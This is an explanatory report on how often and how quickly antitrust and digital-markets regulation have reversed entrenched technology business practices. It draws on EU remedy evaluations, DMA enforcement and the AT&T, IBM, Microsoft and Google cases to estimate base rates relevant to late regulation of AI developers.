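# How often regulation reverses entrenched technology business practices, and how fast

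## What counts as a reversal and when the clock starts

Technology regulation is the law that governments and courts use to control how firms such as Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft treat their users, their rivals and the businesses that depend on them. Much of it works after the fact, when an authority orders a company to stop a profitable practice that has helped it grow for years. Most of the older cases fall under competition law (called antitrust law in the US), while many newer ones fall under privacy statutes, app store rules and laws that make rival products work together.

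Past attempts to regulate entrenched technology practices can help forecast how governments will treat artificial intelligence. If AI developers build large businesses before lawmakers try to restrict them, these attempts are the closest available evidence of how often such restrictions work and how many years they take. Counting them first requires deciding what counts as a reversal and which dates to measure between.

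### Three grades of reversal

An entrenched practice is a profitable way of doing business that a dominant firm has followed for years and that others have built around. A well-documented example is Google's treatment of comparison shopping services, websites that gather offers from many online sellers. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017), Google began placing its own comparison service at or near the top of its search results in Germany and the United Kingdom in January 2008. Its ranking algorithms demoted competing services, and even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. By the time the Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, ruled against the practice in June 2017, Google had extended it to 13 countries. Traffic to its service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom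 and 35-fold in Germany.

People who say that such a practice has ended may mean any of these things:

- **Formal change:** the firm alters its written rules or its product to answer a law or order.
- **Working change:** the people the rule protects can in fact do what the firm used to prevent.
- **Market change:** prices, market shares or profits move because the practice ended.

In a hypothetical case, an app store forbids developers to send customers to a payment page outside the store, and it takes €3 of every €10 sale made inside. A regulator orders the store to drop the ban. The store deletes the clause but, in the same update, adds a fee of €2.60 on every €10 sale made through an outside link. The developer must also pay a card processor, say €0.50. Selling outside now costs €3.10, ten cents more than selling inside, so hardly any developer does it even though the ban is gone.

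This counts as a formal change because the contract no longer contains the ban, but it fails as a working change because developers still have no outside payment option worth using. If the store had set its new fee at €0.50, an outside sale would have cost €1 and the case would also have counted as a working change. To count as a market change, it would then have needed to produce a result such as lower app prices or lower commission income for the store.

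A law can change a business practice without changing market shares. If it was meant to let customers leave, and they now can but prefer to stay, it has worked, even though anyone looking only at market shares would count it as a failure.

Specialists in competition law make much the same distinction. The OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* gives remedies two aims, to stop the abusive conduct and to create conditions in which competition can return. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, written by people who co-wrote a study for the Commission, distinguishes implementing a remedy from achieving the objective the Commission set in its decision. Implementation is enough if the only objective was to stop the conduct, but if the objective went further, a badly designed remedy can fail even when the firm carries it out in full.

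Google's response to the 2017 decision falls into this gap. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Kelkoo Disclosure)* (2025) dates Google's compliance mechanism to 28 September 2017. From that day, other comparison services could bid at auction for places in the product ad boxes on Google's results page. Google bids for those places too, as Fortune (2018) reported, and more than a year after the auction began, a range of comparison services told the Commission in writing that the auction did not comply with the decision. Google disagrees, and its spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the approach had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

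Both sides have money at stake. The clicks show that rivals got into the boxes, but not what they paid to be there or whether Google gave them the same treatment as its own service, which the Commission had demanded. Google clearly made a formal change, but whether it changed much in practice is in dispute. In July 2025 the tribunal, a British court hearing claims by the comparison service Kelkoo and others, was still ordering Google to hand over internal documents on why it had chosen the auction over the alternatives.

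### From complaint to effect

The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) sets out the usual course of a European case against a dominant firm. A case starts with a complaint or on the Commission's own initiative. The Commission defines the market and assesses whether the firm dominates it, which it considers unlikely below a 40% share. It collects documents, sometimes by inspecting the firm's premises, and then either closes the case or investigates in depth. After an in-depth investigation, it may send a statement of objections, the formal list of charges. The firm reads the file, replies in writing and can ask for a hearing, after which the Commission may drop some or all of the charges. If it does not, it adopts a decision. The firm can appeal to the General Court and then, on points of law only, to the Court of Justice.

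An appeal to the Court of Justice does not in principle suspend the decision, so a firm may have to change its product to comply years before it knows whether it has lost. Any effect on rivals and customers comes later.

The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2021) dates nearly every step of the Google Shopping case. Complaints arrived from November 2009, and the Commission opened proceedings on 30 November 2010. It tried to settle from March 2013. Google made three offers, and the Commission's preliminary view was that the third could meet its concerns. Nineteen complainants commented, and in September 2014 the Commission told Google that it could not accept the offer. It issued a statement of objections on 15 April 2015 and a second in July 2016, and reached its decision on 27 June 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice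 upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) reports that the final appeal failed on 10 September 2024.

These dates yield a dozen different durations for a single case, in years:

| Clock starts | Decision (June 2017) | Auction begins (September 2017) | Last appeal fails (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice begins (January 2008) | 9.5 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| First complaints (November 2009) | 7.6 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
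| Proceedings open (November 2010) | 6.6 | 6.8 | 13.8 |
| Statement of objections (April 2015) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 9.4 |

The case took almost seventeen years, but the Commission went from charges to decision in a little over two. A critic of slow enforcement can cite the first figure and a defender the second, and both would be accurate. The table has no column for working change because the parties disagree about whether it has happened.

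Published averages also depend on when the clock starts. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission took around four years on average to close a competition investigation with a formal decision. The auditors counted from the registration of a case, usually when officials had enough evidence to start a preliminary investigation. Consultants who prepared a study for the European Commission (2024) noted that the starting point "is not always straightforward" and counted from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier. Commission officials had advised them that registration or formal opening would not reflect the true length of proceedings. Their average was 4.54 years. The two averages also cover different time periods, so the different starting points may not explain the whole gap.

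Both averages count time only up to the decision, so they are minimums for how long developers or rivals waited for relief. In a case like Google Shopping, the time after the decision could be the longest part of the wait.

A forecaster can start the clock at the first complaint or official step to estimate how long a government would need to reverse a practice once it decided to act. Starting when the practice began is better for estimating how long the public will live with it, because that includes the years when no authority was trying to change it.

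### Four routes to change

A prohibition decision is a regulator's finding that a firm broke the law, with an order to stop. In the EU, it can bring a fine of up to 10% of the firm's annual turnover. In about 80% of the EU's prohibition decisions outside cartel cases between 2003 and 2022, the Commission did little more than order the firm to stop the conduct, according to the Wolters Kluwer article. In Google's case, the Commission set the principle that the company must treat rival services equally, gave it 90 days, and left it to work out how to comply. A firm with that freedom will tend to look for the least costly way to comply.

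A commitment decision is a settlement that makes a firm's own promises binding without a finding that it broke the law. The Commission states its concerns, the firm makes an offer, and other companies in the market comment on it. The firm faces a fine only if it later breaks its promises. In the European Commission study, cases against dominant firms took 3.95 years on average when they ended in commitments and 5.59 years when they ended in a prohibition. Some of that difference may arise because firms settle more readily over practices they value less. A failed settlement attempt also lengthens a case. The attempt in Google Shopping took about eighteen months, and the European Court of Auditors found that some companies under investigation had prolonged proceedings with ineffective offers.

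In a private lawsuit, the injured party goes to court without waiting for a regulator. The U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024) lets any person or firm facing loss from an antitrust violation ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The plaintiff chooses the target and starts the clock by filing. A suit for damages compensates people for past harm, but the firm can pay and continue the practice.

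The fourth route, the advance rule, is a law that sets duties for large firms before anyone has proved wrongdoing. The leading example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which binds the large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission proposed the law in December 2020, it entered into force in November 2022, and the first designations followed in September 2023. Gatekeepers then had six months to comply, so most changes became visible only in March 2024. That is six months after designation and three years and three months after the proposal. Neither figure includes the studies and parliamentary requests that led up to the proposal.

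The same review claims that case-by-case enforcement would have needed "a significantly longer timeframe" to deliver the same benefits. That is plausible given the averages above, but the institution making this judgement also drafted the law and enforces it. The review acknowledges that some gatekeepers have chosen approaches that may delay or limit effective implementation. A statutory deadline can set the date of the formal change but has less influence over the change in practice.

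Whatever the route, the authority's order is called a remedy. A conduct remedy requires the firm to behave differently, for instance by rewriting its contracts, while a structural remedy requires it to sell or separate part of the business. Some remedies fall between the two, such as an order that an airline transfer airport slots. Structural remedies are rare in Europe. Only one of the 57 prohibition decisions in the Wolters Kluwer count imposed one. Conduct remedies need continued monitoring because the firm keeps both the asset and the motive for its original conduct. Google, for example, sent weekly reports to the Commission, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal ordered it to disclose almost five years of them, from October 2017 to June 2022.

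### Counting cases, and the question about AI

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If regulators went after twenty practices and eleven reached working change, the base rate for working change is 55%. The twenty are the reference class, the set of past cases taken as comparable to the one being forecast, and most disagreements about base rates are about which cases belong in it. For example, European cases against dominant firms most often involve energy and information technology companies. Including the energy cases gives a larger sample but requires assuming that a gas supplier gives up a practice about as readily as a search company does.

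Cases that are still unfinished when the count is made are called censored, and only their minimum duration is known. For example, a lawsuit that began in December 2022 and is still running in December 2026 has lasted at least four years. Leaving these cases out makes enforcement look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Survival analysis, a standard statistical method, includes them by using their minimum durations.

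A case that the authority abandons is over, and it belongs in the base rate as a failure if the practice survived. The durations in the European Commission study cover only proceedings that ended in a decision, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how long a completed case takes, but not how likely a case is to be completed.

The forecasting question is whether governments can impose a late constraint on AI developers, and how quickly. A late constraint is a binding limit imposed on an industry after its products and revenues are established and customers and investors depend on them. These limits differ greatly in what a company must give up.

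A product limit restricts one feature, use or data source of an AI product. The European Commission is already working on some. Its review describes talks with gatekeepers about how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies to training AI models. It also describes proceedings, opened in January 2026, that will specify what Google must do to make Android interoperable with AI services. A core limit restricts which models a developer may train or deploy, or how fast. Examples would be a ceiling on the computing power used in training and a compulsory wait before releasing a stronger model.

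Google Shopping resembles a product limit, because the Commission told Google how to treat one kind of search result and left the search engine and the advertising business in place. Base rates from such cases apply fairly directly to product limits. Applying them to core limits requires assuming that a company would give up control over its main line of development about as readily as Google gave up the exclusive use of a box on a results page. Orders to sell part of a business are closer to core limits in how much the firm loses, but there are far fewer of them.

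## Success rates and durations across whole sets of antitrust cases

The largest set of antitrust cases with known outcomes comes from the European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, published in February 2025. A consortium led by the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA listed all 108 non-cartel decisions the Commission adopted from 2003 to 2022 (57 prohibitions and 51 commitments). It then examined twelve of them in depth to see whether the remedies had worked.

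### Twelve decisions examined in depth

The evaluators did not choose the twelve at random. According to *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025), they first dropped the 45 of 57 prohibitions that only told a firm to stop. They also dropped decisions that courts had annulled or were still reviewing, which left seven prohibitions and 49 commitments. The Commission's contract required at least five prohibitions and seven commitments, so the evaluators took the five prohibitions they considered most important. They ranked the commitments by signs of prominence, such as the decision's length and number of downloads, and adjusted the list to cover different industries and years.

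For each case, the team interviewed Commission officials, the firm and other companies in the market. They then rated whether the firm had carried out the remedy and whether the remedy had met the decision's objective. The first rating corresponds to formal change. The second is closest to working change, although some objectives also concerned prices and market structure. Both ratings are judgements based largely on interviews. Arenas notes that a statistical analysis would have limited the team to far fewer cases.

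The Microsoft decision contained two separate remedies, so twelve decisions yield thirteen results:

| Firm or case | Year | Route | What the remedy required | Implemented | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2004 | Prohibition | Offer Windows without its media player | Fully | No |
| Microsoft | 2004 | Prohibition | Give rivals technical information | Partly | Partly |
| Mastercard | 2007 | Prohibition | Limit fees between banks on card payments | No | No |
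| Rambus (memory chip patents) | 2009 | Commitment | Cap royalties | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines, Iberia | 2010 | Commitment | Release airport slots | Partly | Partly |
| ENI (gas) | 2010 | Commitment | Sell assets | Fully | Partly |
| E-books | 2012 | Commitment | Change contracts | Fully | Partly |
| Deutsche Bahn (railways) | 2013 | Commitment | Open infrastructure and separate operations | Fully | Fully |
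| Motorola (mobile phone patents) | 2014 | Prohibition | Remove contract clauses | Fully | Fully |
| ARA (waste recycling) | 2016 | Prohibition | Sell assets | Fully | Fully |
| AB InBev (beer) | 2019 | Prohibition | Label products in several languages | Fully | Fully |
| Broadcom (chips) | 2020 | Commitment | Remove contract clauses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aspen (medicines) | 2021 | Commitment | Cap prices | Fully | Fully |

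Excluding Broadcom, firms fully implemented nine of twelve remedies (75%). Only five of the twelve (42%) were fully effective, while five were partly effective and two failed. If the twelve were a random sample from a large population, the 95% confidence interval for the fully effective share would be about 15% to 72%. The way the evaluators picked the remedies adds uncertainty that this interval does not include.

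Five of the twelve cases concern technology: both Microsoft remedies, Motorola, Rambus and e-books. Firms fully implemented four of these remedies, but only the Motorola remedy was fully effective, a rate of 20% compared with 57% (four of seven) in the other industries. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, since one more success would double the technology rate. The e-books case is less relevant to a dominant firm's own practices because it concerned agreements between companies. Without it, the technology rate is one in four.

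Microsoft did everything the order on its media player required, but the evaluators still found no effect. Incomplete technical documentation delayed its second remedy for years. Rambus capped its royalties as promised, but Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix* reports that the market had already adapted to Rambus's pricing, so prices fell less than expected. In the one complete success, Motorola had to remove clauses from a contract, a requirement that is easy to specify and check.

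The same article describes structural remedies as always implemented and generally effective, and it attributes most of the failures to conduct remedies. The table gives that claim only modest support. The evaluators studied two sales of assets, and one was only partly effective. If the two remedies that mixed conduct and structure are counted with them, two of the four fully succeeded, compared with three of the eight pure conduct remedies. These are too few cases to settle which type works better.

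Effectiveness differs more by date. None of the seven remedies imposed before 2013 was fully effective, while all five imposed since then with a clear result were. Paul Weiss' *20 years of antitrust remedies in review* repeats the evaluators' explanation that the Commission has become better at designing remedies. That may be true, but the later cases were also easier. They involve beer labels, a cancer-drug price cap and a recycling company, and Motorola is the only technology firm among them. The evaluators excluded the Commission's three big decisions against Google from 2017 to 2019.

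### What the excluded cases would change

The evaluators left out seven decisions for legal reasons. Five were still under court review: Google Shopping, Google Android, Google AdSense (which concerned search advertising on other websites), the International Skating Union's rules for athletes, and gas supplies in central and eastern Europe. Courts had annulled the other two, which concerned music royalties and cross-border pay television.

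Excluding annulled remedies makes sense for a study of remedy design, because they had no fair chance to work. But a forecaster who wants to know how often an authority succeeds has to include them. If each annulled decision counts as one failed remedy, the rate of full effectiveness drops from five in twelve to five in fourteen, or 36%. Adding the five cases under review gives a range from 26%, if all fail, to 53%, if all succeed.

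Later judgments narrow the range slightly. The Court of Justice upheld the decisions on Google Shopping, the skating union and gas supplies, while the General Court annulled the AdSense decision in 2024. Counting AdSense as a failure lowers the upper limit to 47%. For technology alone, adding the three Google cases puts the rate between one in eight and three in eight. These figures measure the success of orders and could understate how often a practice ended, because an order may have changed what a firm did before a court annulled it.

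Excluding cases under court review probably makes the record look better than it is. A firm has more reason to fight an order in court when it wants to keep the practice, so these cases are likely to involve the practices that firms valued most. They also most resemble the case of an AI developer defending its main product.

The study did not assess whether firms obeyed the 45 prohibitions that only required them to stop their conduct, which is a larger gap. The outcome table therefore has no success rate for the Commission's most common kind of order.

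### How often courts annul decisions

Most prohibitions are challenged in court. *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 4.54-year average for European proceedings, counted legal challenges to 215 decisions adopted between May 2004 and December 2022, including cartel decisions. Companies challenged 98 of the 163 prohibitions, or 60%. Firms rarely have grounds to challenge commitment decisions, because they write the remedies themselves. Only six of the 52 commitment decisions were challenged, all by third parties.

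The Commission usually wins antitrust cases at the Court of Justice. *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025) covers the Court's competition judgments from November 2014 to November 2024. The Commission lost 30 of the 122 antitrust cases (25%) at least in part. Fifteen of those losses were on purely procedural grounds, such as officials violating a company's rights during the investigation. The Commission can sometimes correct such a mistake by adopting the decision again, and 13 of the 215 decisions in the consultants' count were re-adoptions.

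The Commission lost one of the eleven cases (9%) that concerned only abuse of dominance, against the chip maker Intel. It lost five of the fifteen cases that combined abuse of dominance with unlawful agreements. Across both groups, it lost six of 26 cases, or 23%.

Schrepel and Parrish did not count judgments of the lower General Court, where some cases end. Besides annulling the AdSense fine, that court annulled a €997 million fine on the chip maker Qualcomm in 2022. It also annulled part of the Google Android decision that year, but it upheld the finding on the tying of certain apps and cut the €4.3 billion fine by only €200 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* (2022). Among five of the largest technology cases, the Commission has won Google Shopping, kept most of Android and lost its fines in the Intel,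 Qualcomm and AdSense cases. Five cases can't replace a full count, but they suggest that the 9% figure is too low for contested orders against large technology firms.

Before the Intel judgment of January 2022, courts had fully annulled only one Commission finding of abuse since 1979, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court demands a vigorous effects based analysis for rebates cases* (2022). In Chillin'Competition's *Judicial review and Article 102 TFEU* (2018), the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo points out that an authority that pursues only the cases it is certain to win will seldom lose, however strict the judges are. The Commission's past success rate will therefore overstate its chances if it takes on harder cases. AI would give it many such cases, because the markets are new and there are few precedents.

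The Intel case also shows how long a final ruling can take. TRT World's *Intel wins court appeal against EU's $1.2B antitrust fine* reports that complaints reached the Commission in 2000. The Commission fined Intel in 2009 over rebates it had given customers between 2002 and 2007. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. The General Court reversed itself in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed that result in October 2024, seventeen years after the rebates ended.

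### American studies of monopoly remedies

The European evaluators measured each remedy against its stated objective. US researchers have more often asked whether consumers gained from lower prices or higher output. This tests whether the market changed, and it is a harder test to pass.

Richard Posner's *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970) counted cases since the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, and tabulated how long they took and how they ended. It covers the litigation in much more detail than what happened in the markets afterwards. William Kovacic's *Failed Expectations* (1989) traced the government's attempts to break up dominant firms and found that they had mostly disappointed their supporters.

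Robert Crandall's *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) examined industries in which the government had won a break-up and found little benefit to consumers, with the break-up of the telephone company AT&T as the main exception. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2004), by Crandall and Kenneth Elzinga, reached a similarly sceptical conclusion about orders to change conduct.

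These results are consistent with the European ones, since a practice can end without changing the market. For the same reason, the American studies cannot supply a base rate for how often practices end. They are better evidence that winning a monopoly case has seldom changed the market enough for economists to detect a difference.

The four studies are not independent either, since Crandall wrote or co-wrote two of them. Crandall also opposes stronger action against digital platforms. In *Antitrust Reform in the Digital Era*, he and Hazlett call the evidence of harm from the leading platforms scant and warn against creating a special regulator for them. They also criticise the economist John Kwoka for judging American merger policy on 49 transactions out of thousands. Studies of monopoly remedies are open to a similar objection, because the government has broken up few dominant firms and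 the industries with good enough data to study may be unlike the rest.

### How long a decision takes

Steppe and colleagues found that the median prohibition decision for abuse of dominance took 5.57 years, while the median commitment decision in such cases took 3.56 years. Durations vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.58 years for prohibitions and 1.85 years for commitments. A forecast of five or six years for a prohibition should therefore allow for a range of about three to eight years.

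Cases that began with a formal complaint took longest. The median for prohibitions in these cases, including those against unlawful agreements, was 7.22 years, compared with 3.97 years when the Commission started the investigation itself.

Some of this gap comes from the method, which counts time from a formal complaint even if officials do nothing with it for a year, but does not count time from an informal one. The method cannot explain the whole gap, because commitment decisions that began with a formal complaint took a median of 3.67 years, barely more than the 3.56 years for those the Commission started itself. Long delays arise mainly when there is a complainant and the firm refuses to settle. Only 17 prohibitions were of this kind, so a few very slow cases have a large effect on the result.

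The remedies study reports much shorter averages, about 45 months for prohibition proceedings and about 26 for commitment proceedings, according to Wolters Kluwer. Steppe and colleagues found averages of 60 months (5.0 years) for prohibitions outside cartel cases and 49 months (4.1 years) for commitments. The two studies cover nearly the same decisions, 108 in one and 103 in the other, so the choice of cases cannot explain gaps of 15 and 23 months.

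Wolters Kluwer's 45-month figure is probably shorter than the 5.57-year figure because it counts from a later starting point. Wolters Kluwer does not specify that point, but the formal opening of proceedings would fit, since officials have usually spent months gathering evidence by then. In Google Shopping, about a year passed between the first complaints and the formal opening. For a forecast about AI, 45 months is a reasonable guide to the time left once an authority has opened a case, and 5.57 years is better for a case that has yet to begin.

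The Commission can act faster by issuing an interim measure, a temporary order made before an investigation is finished, if waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage to competition. It used this power only once between May 2004 and the end of 2022, in an October 2019 order against Broadcom over exclusive dealing. That order came 11.7 months after the Commission's first step in the case. National competition authorities in the EU and UK adopted 51 interim measures over roughly the same period.

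Among the lawyers the consultants interviewed, about 17% of those who answered attributed this restraint to the burden of proof, which they said prevents the Commission from acting early in an investigation. One said the preparation could be as demanding as for a final decision. The Commission acted quickly against Broadcom, which later settled with commitments, but this was the only case in the remedies study without a clear outcome. The case had no monitoring trustee (an outside expert who checks compliance), and according to Wolters Kluwer, the key market players refused to comment on whether the commitments had made a difference.

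### The Digital Markets Act's record so far

Delays like Intel's helped persuade EU lawmakers to write the Digital Markets Act, the advance rule for designated gatekeepers. Its history is short enough to set out in full:

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| November 2022 | The law enters into force | 23 |
| September 2023 | The Commission designates the first gatekeepers | 33 |
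| March 2024 | The duties take effect, and the Commission opens five non-compliance proceedings against Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet | 39 |
| June 2024 | It opens a sixth, against Apple | 42 |
| April 2025 | It finds Apple and Meta in breach and closes another Apple case after the company makes changes | 52 |
| November 2025 | It opens a seventh, against Google | 59 |
| July 2026 | It finds Google in breach in two cases | 67 |

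When the European Commission reviewed the law in April 2026, the seven proceedings had led to two breach findings and one closure after changes, and four cases were still open. Apple's fine concerned steering customers to offers outside its app store, and Meta's concerned users' choices about personal data. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, attributes this to Google's treatment of search results and its restrictions on developers in its Play Store. Those decisions brought the totals to four breach findings, one closure and two open cases. The open cases concerned Apple's rules for alternative apps and whether Google demotes media publishers in search results.

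Of the six proceedings opened in 2024, three ended after 13 months and two after 28. The sixth was still open in July 2026, after 25 months, so its final duration is unknown. All these times run from the formal opening, so the fairest comparison is the 45-month average for prohibitions. The new law is faster by that measure, even in the two 28-month cases. The Commission no longer has to define a market or prove that a firm dominates it in each case, because designation has already established the firm's position.

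The comparison changes if it includes the time spent making the law. Google received its first breach finding 67 months, or almost 5.6 years, after the Commission proposed the Act, which is about as long as the median prohibition for abuse of dominance took. The law has to be made only once, so later cases can use the shorter procedure. For AI, the longer figure applies wherever the necessary law does not exist yet.

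The European Commission opens proceedings only when it suspects a breach, so four breach findings in five completed proceedings do not mean that gatekeepers break the rules 80% of the time. The Commission relies mainly on continuous talks with the seven gatekeepers, which had 23 designated services in April 2026. Many product changes happened without a formal case. The Commission counts more than 40 companies that have built the law's new data transfer tools into their services, and reports that a significant share of users now refuse to let gatekeepers combine their data. Both findings suggest that the law is changing practices, although they come from its enforcer.

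According to the European Commission's Google Search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google still ranks its own comparison shopping, flight, train and lodging services more favourably than rival services. The finding on shopping came nine years after the Commission first ordered equal treatment in Google Shopping and more than eighteen years after the practice began. In the Commission's view, Google's changes since 2017 had not brought equal treatment. This does not establish that Google violated the 2017 order, because the finding rests on a different law with a broader duty.

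*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. The law allows fines of up to 10%. The decision orders Google to stop favouring nine services, but it makes no finding on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results.

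## Monopoly suits against AT&amp;T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta

The US government has tried to break up a telephone or technology company in six monopoly cases since 1969. Only AT&T was broken up, under a settlement it agreed to before the judge ruled. The government dropped its case against IBM, won a breakup order against Microsoft but lost it on appeal, and lost to Meta at trial. It won two cases against Google, but both judges refused to order the sales it wanted. The European Commission has brought three large cases against Google and has pressed for a partial sale in one.

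| Case | Suit filed or proceedings opened | Finding | Breakup sought | Result | First change in the practice | Years to first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None, dropped in January 1982 | Yes | No remedy | June 1969 | 0.4 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | None, settled in January 1982 | Yes | Breakup | January 1984 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Yes | Conduct decree until May 2011 | July 2001 | 3.1 |
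| Google Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | Yes | Conduct rules for six years | By September 2025 | Up to 4.9 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost in November 2025 | Yes | No remedy | None | None after 6.0 |
| Google ad tech | January 2023 | April 2025 | Yes | Conduct rules for six years | December 2025 | 2.9 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | No | Order to treat rivals equally | September 2017 | 6.8 |
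| Google Android (EU) | April 2015 | July 2018 | No | Order to stop restrictive contracts | October 2018 | 3.5 |
| Google ad tech (EU) | June 2021 | September 2025 | Yes, provisionally | Unresolved | December 2025 | 4.5 |

The last column measures the time to the first change in a contract, price or product. In most of these cases, rivals and customers waited much longer for a change they could use, and some are still waiting.

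### AT&T and IBM

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone lines, the dominant long-distance network and Western Electric, which made its equipment. Rival long-distance companies such as MCI could reach customers only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T gave them worse connections than it gave its own long-distance service. MCI's customers had to dial more than twenty digits to place a call. The Justice Department had already sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but it settled in 1956 for a decree that left AT&T intact and kept it out of computing.

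The second suit, filed in November 1974, sought a much wider breakup. The trial began in 1981, and that September Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence pointed to violations over many years. AT&T settled four months later. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local companies and kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its research laboratories.

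The local companies then had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, which they did for most customers by late 1986. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, partly because regulators cut the fees that carriers paid to local companies. The case therefore brought formal, working and market change. But the local companies kept their own monopolies for years, and one of their successors bought what remained of AT&T in 2005.

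AT&T was unusually easy to split because its local companies were already separate corporations with their own staff and equipment. AT&T also gained from the settlement, which freed it to enter computing.

IBM sold about 70% of mainframe computers and charged a single price for hardware, software and support, which left little room for companies that sold only one of the three. The Justice Department sued in January 1969 to break up the company. The trial opened in 1975 and ran for about 700 days in court. The department dropped the case as without merit in January 1982, the same day AT&T settled its own case.

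By then IBM had long since abandoned the single price. It announced separate prices for software and services in June 1969, five months after the suit, and an independent software industry grew up around the change. A forecaster who counted only court orders would record a failure, although the practice ended almost at once. It is hard to know how much the suit contributed. IBM planned the change while the department was investigating the company, but the rising cost of writing software also gave it a commercial reason to charge separately.

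### Microsoft

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers in the 1990s. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers might write programs for the browser instead of Windows. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, stopped computer makers from removing it, and signed deals with internet providers that kept Netscape out.

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000 and two months later ordered it split into an operating system company and an applications company. In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. But it struck down the breakup, partly because Jackson had ordered it without hearing evidence on remedies. The Justice Department, under a new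 administration, then stopped seeking a breakup.

A new judge approved the settlement in November 2002. It barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose technical information to other developers. The settlement was due to last five years, but Microsoft was slow to produce usable documentation, and the final parts expired only in May 2011.

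Microsoft first loosened its rules in July 2001, when it let computer makers remove access to Internet Explorer. This made a practical difference to them, but it came too late for Netscape, which had already sold itself to AOL. Internet Explorer soon had more than 90% of the browser market.

### Google Search

For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. The payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. The agreements kept rivals from collecting the search queries they needed to improve their own search engines, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

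The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser immediately and possibly its Android phone software later. They also sought data sharing and a ban on nearly all payments for placement, for up to ten years. Google offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years. Mehta's judgment, which runs for six years, bans exclusive contracts and limits default deals to one year at a time. Google must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and sell them search results and ads while they build their own systems.

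Google can still pay to be the default search engine. Judge Mehta refused to ban the payments because he expected the lost income to harm Google's partners and cripple some of them. An economist for the plaintiffs had predicted that a ban could move up to 31% of queries to rivals, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. A firm thus gains some protection by sharing the proceeds of a practice widely, because ending the practice would hurt many bystanders.

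Google told the court that it had removed the exclusive terms from its contracts before the order. A rival can now win a default without asking a partner to break a long contract, but it still has to outbid Google. When Mehta ruled, no competitor had taken any market share. Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after the ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect much damage, although enthusiasm about AI also lifted the price.

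The US District Court for the District of Columbia issued a further opinion on the judgment's terms in December 2025, and the parties were still arguing over how to carry out the judgment in October 2026. Google had by then complained that the government was demanding more than the court had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the D.C. Circuit to keep the verdict but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.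 The finding that Google broke the law is still not final more than six years after the suit.

### Google's advertising tools

Publishers sell advertising space on their websites using an ad server, which selects the ad for each space, and an ad exchange, which runs auctions among advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX, and it tied them together so that publishers could not easily use one without the other. Publishers paid roughly a fifth of gross revenue to reach advertisers who used Google's buying tool through AdX, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The Justice Department and eight states sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets.

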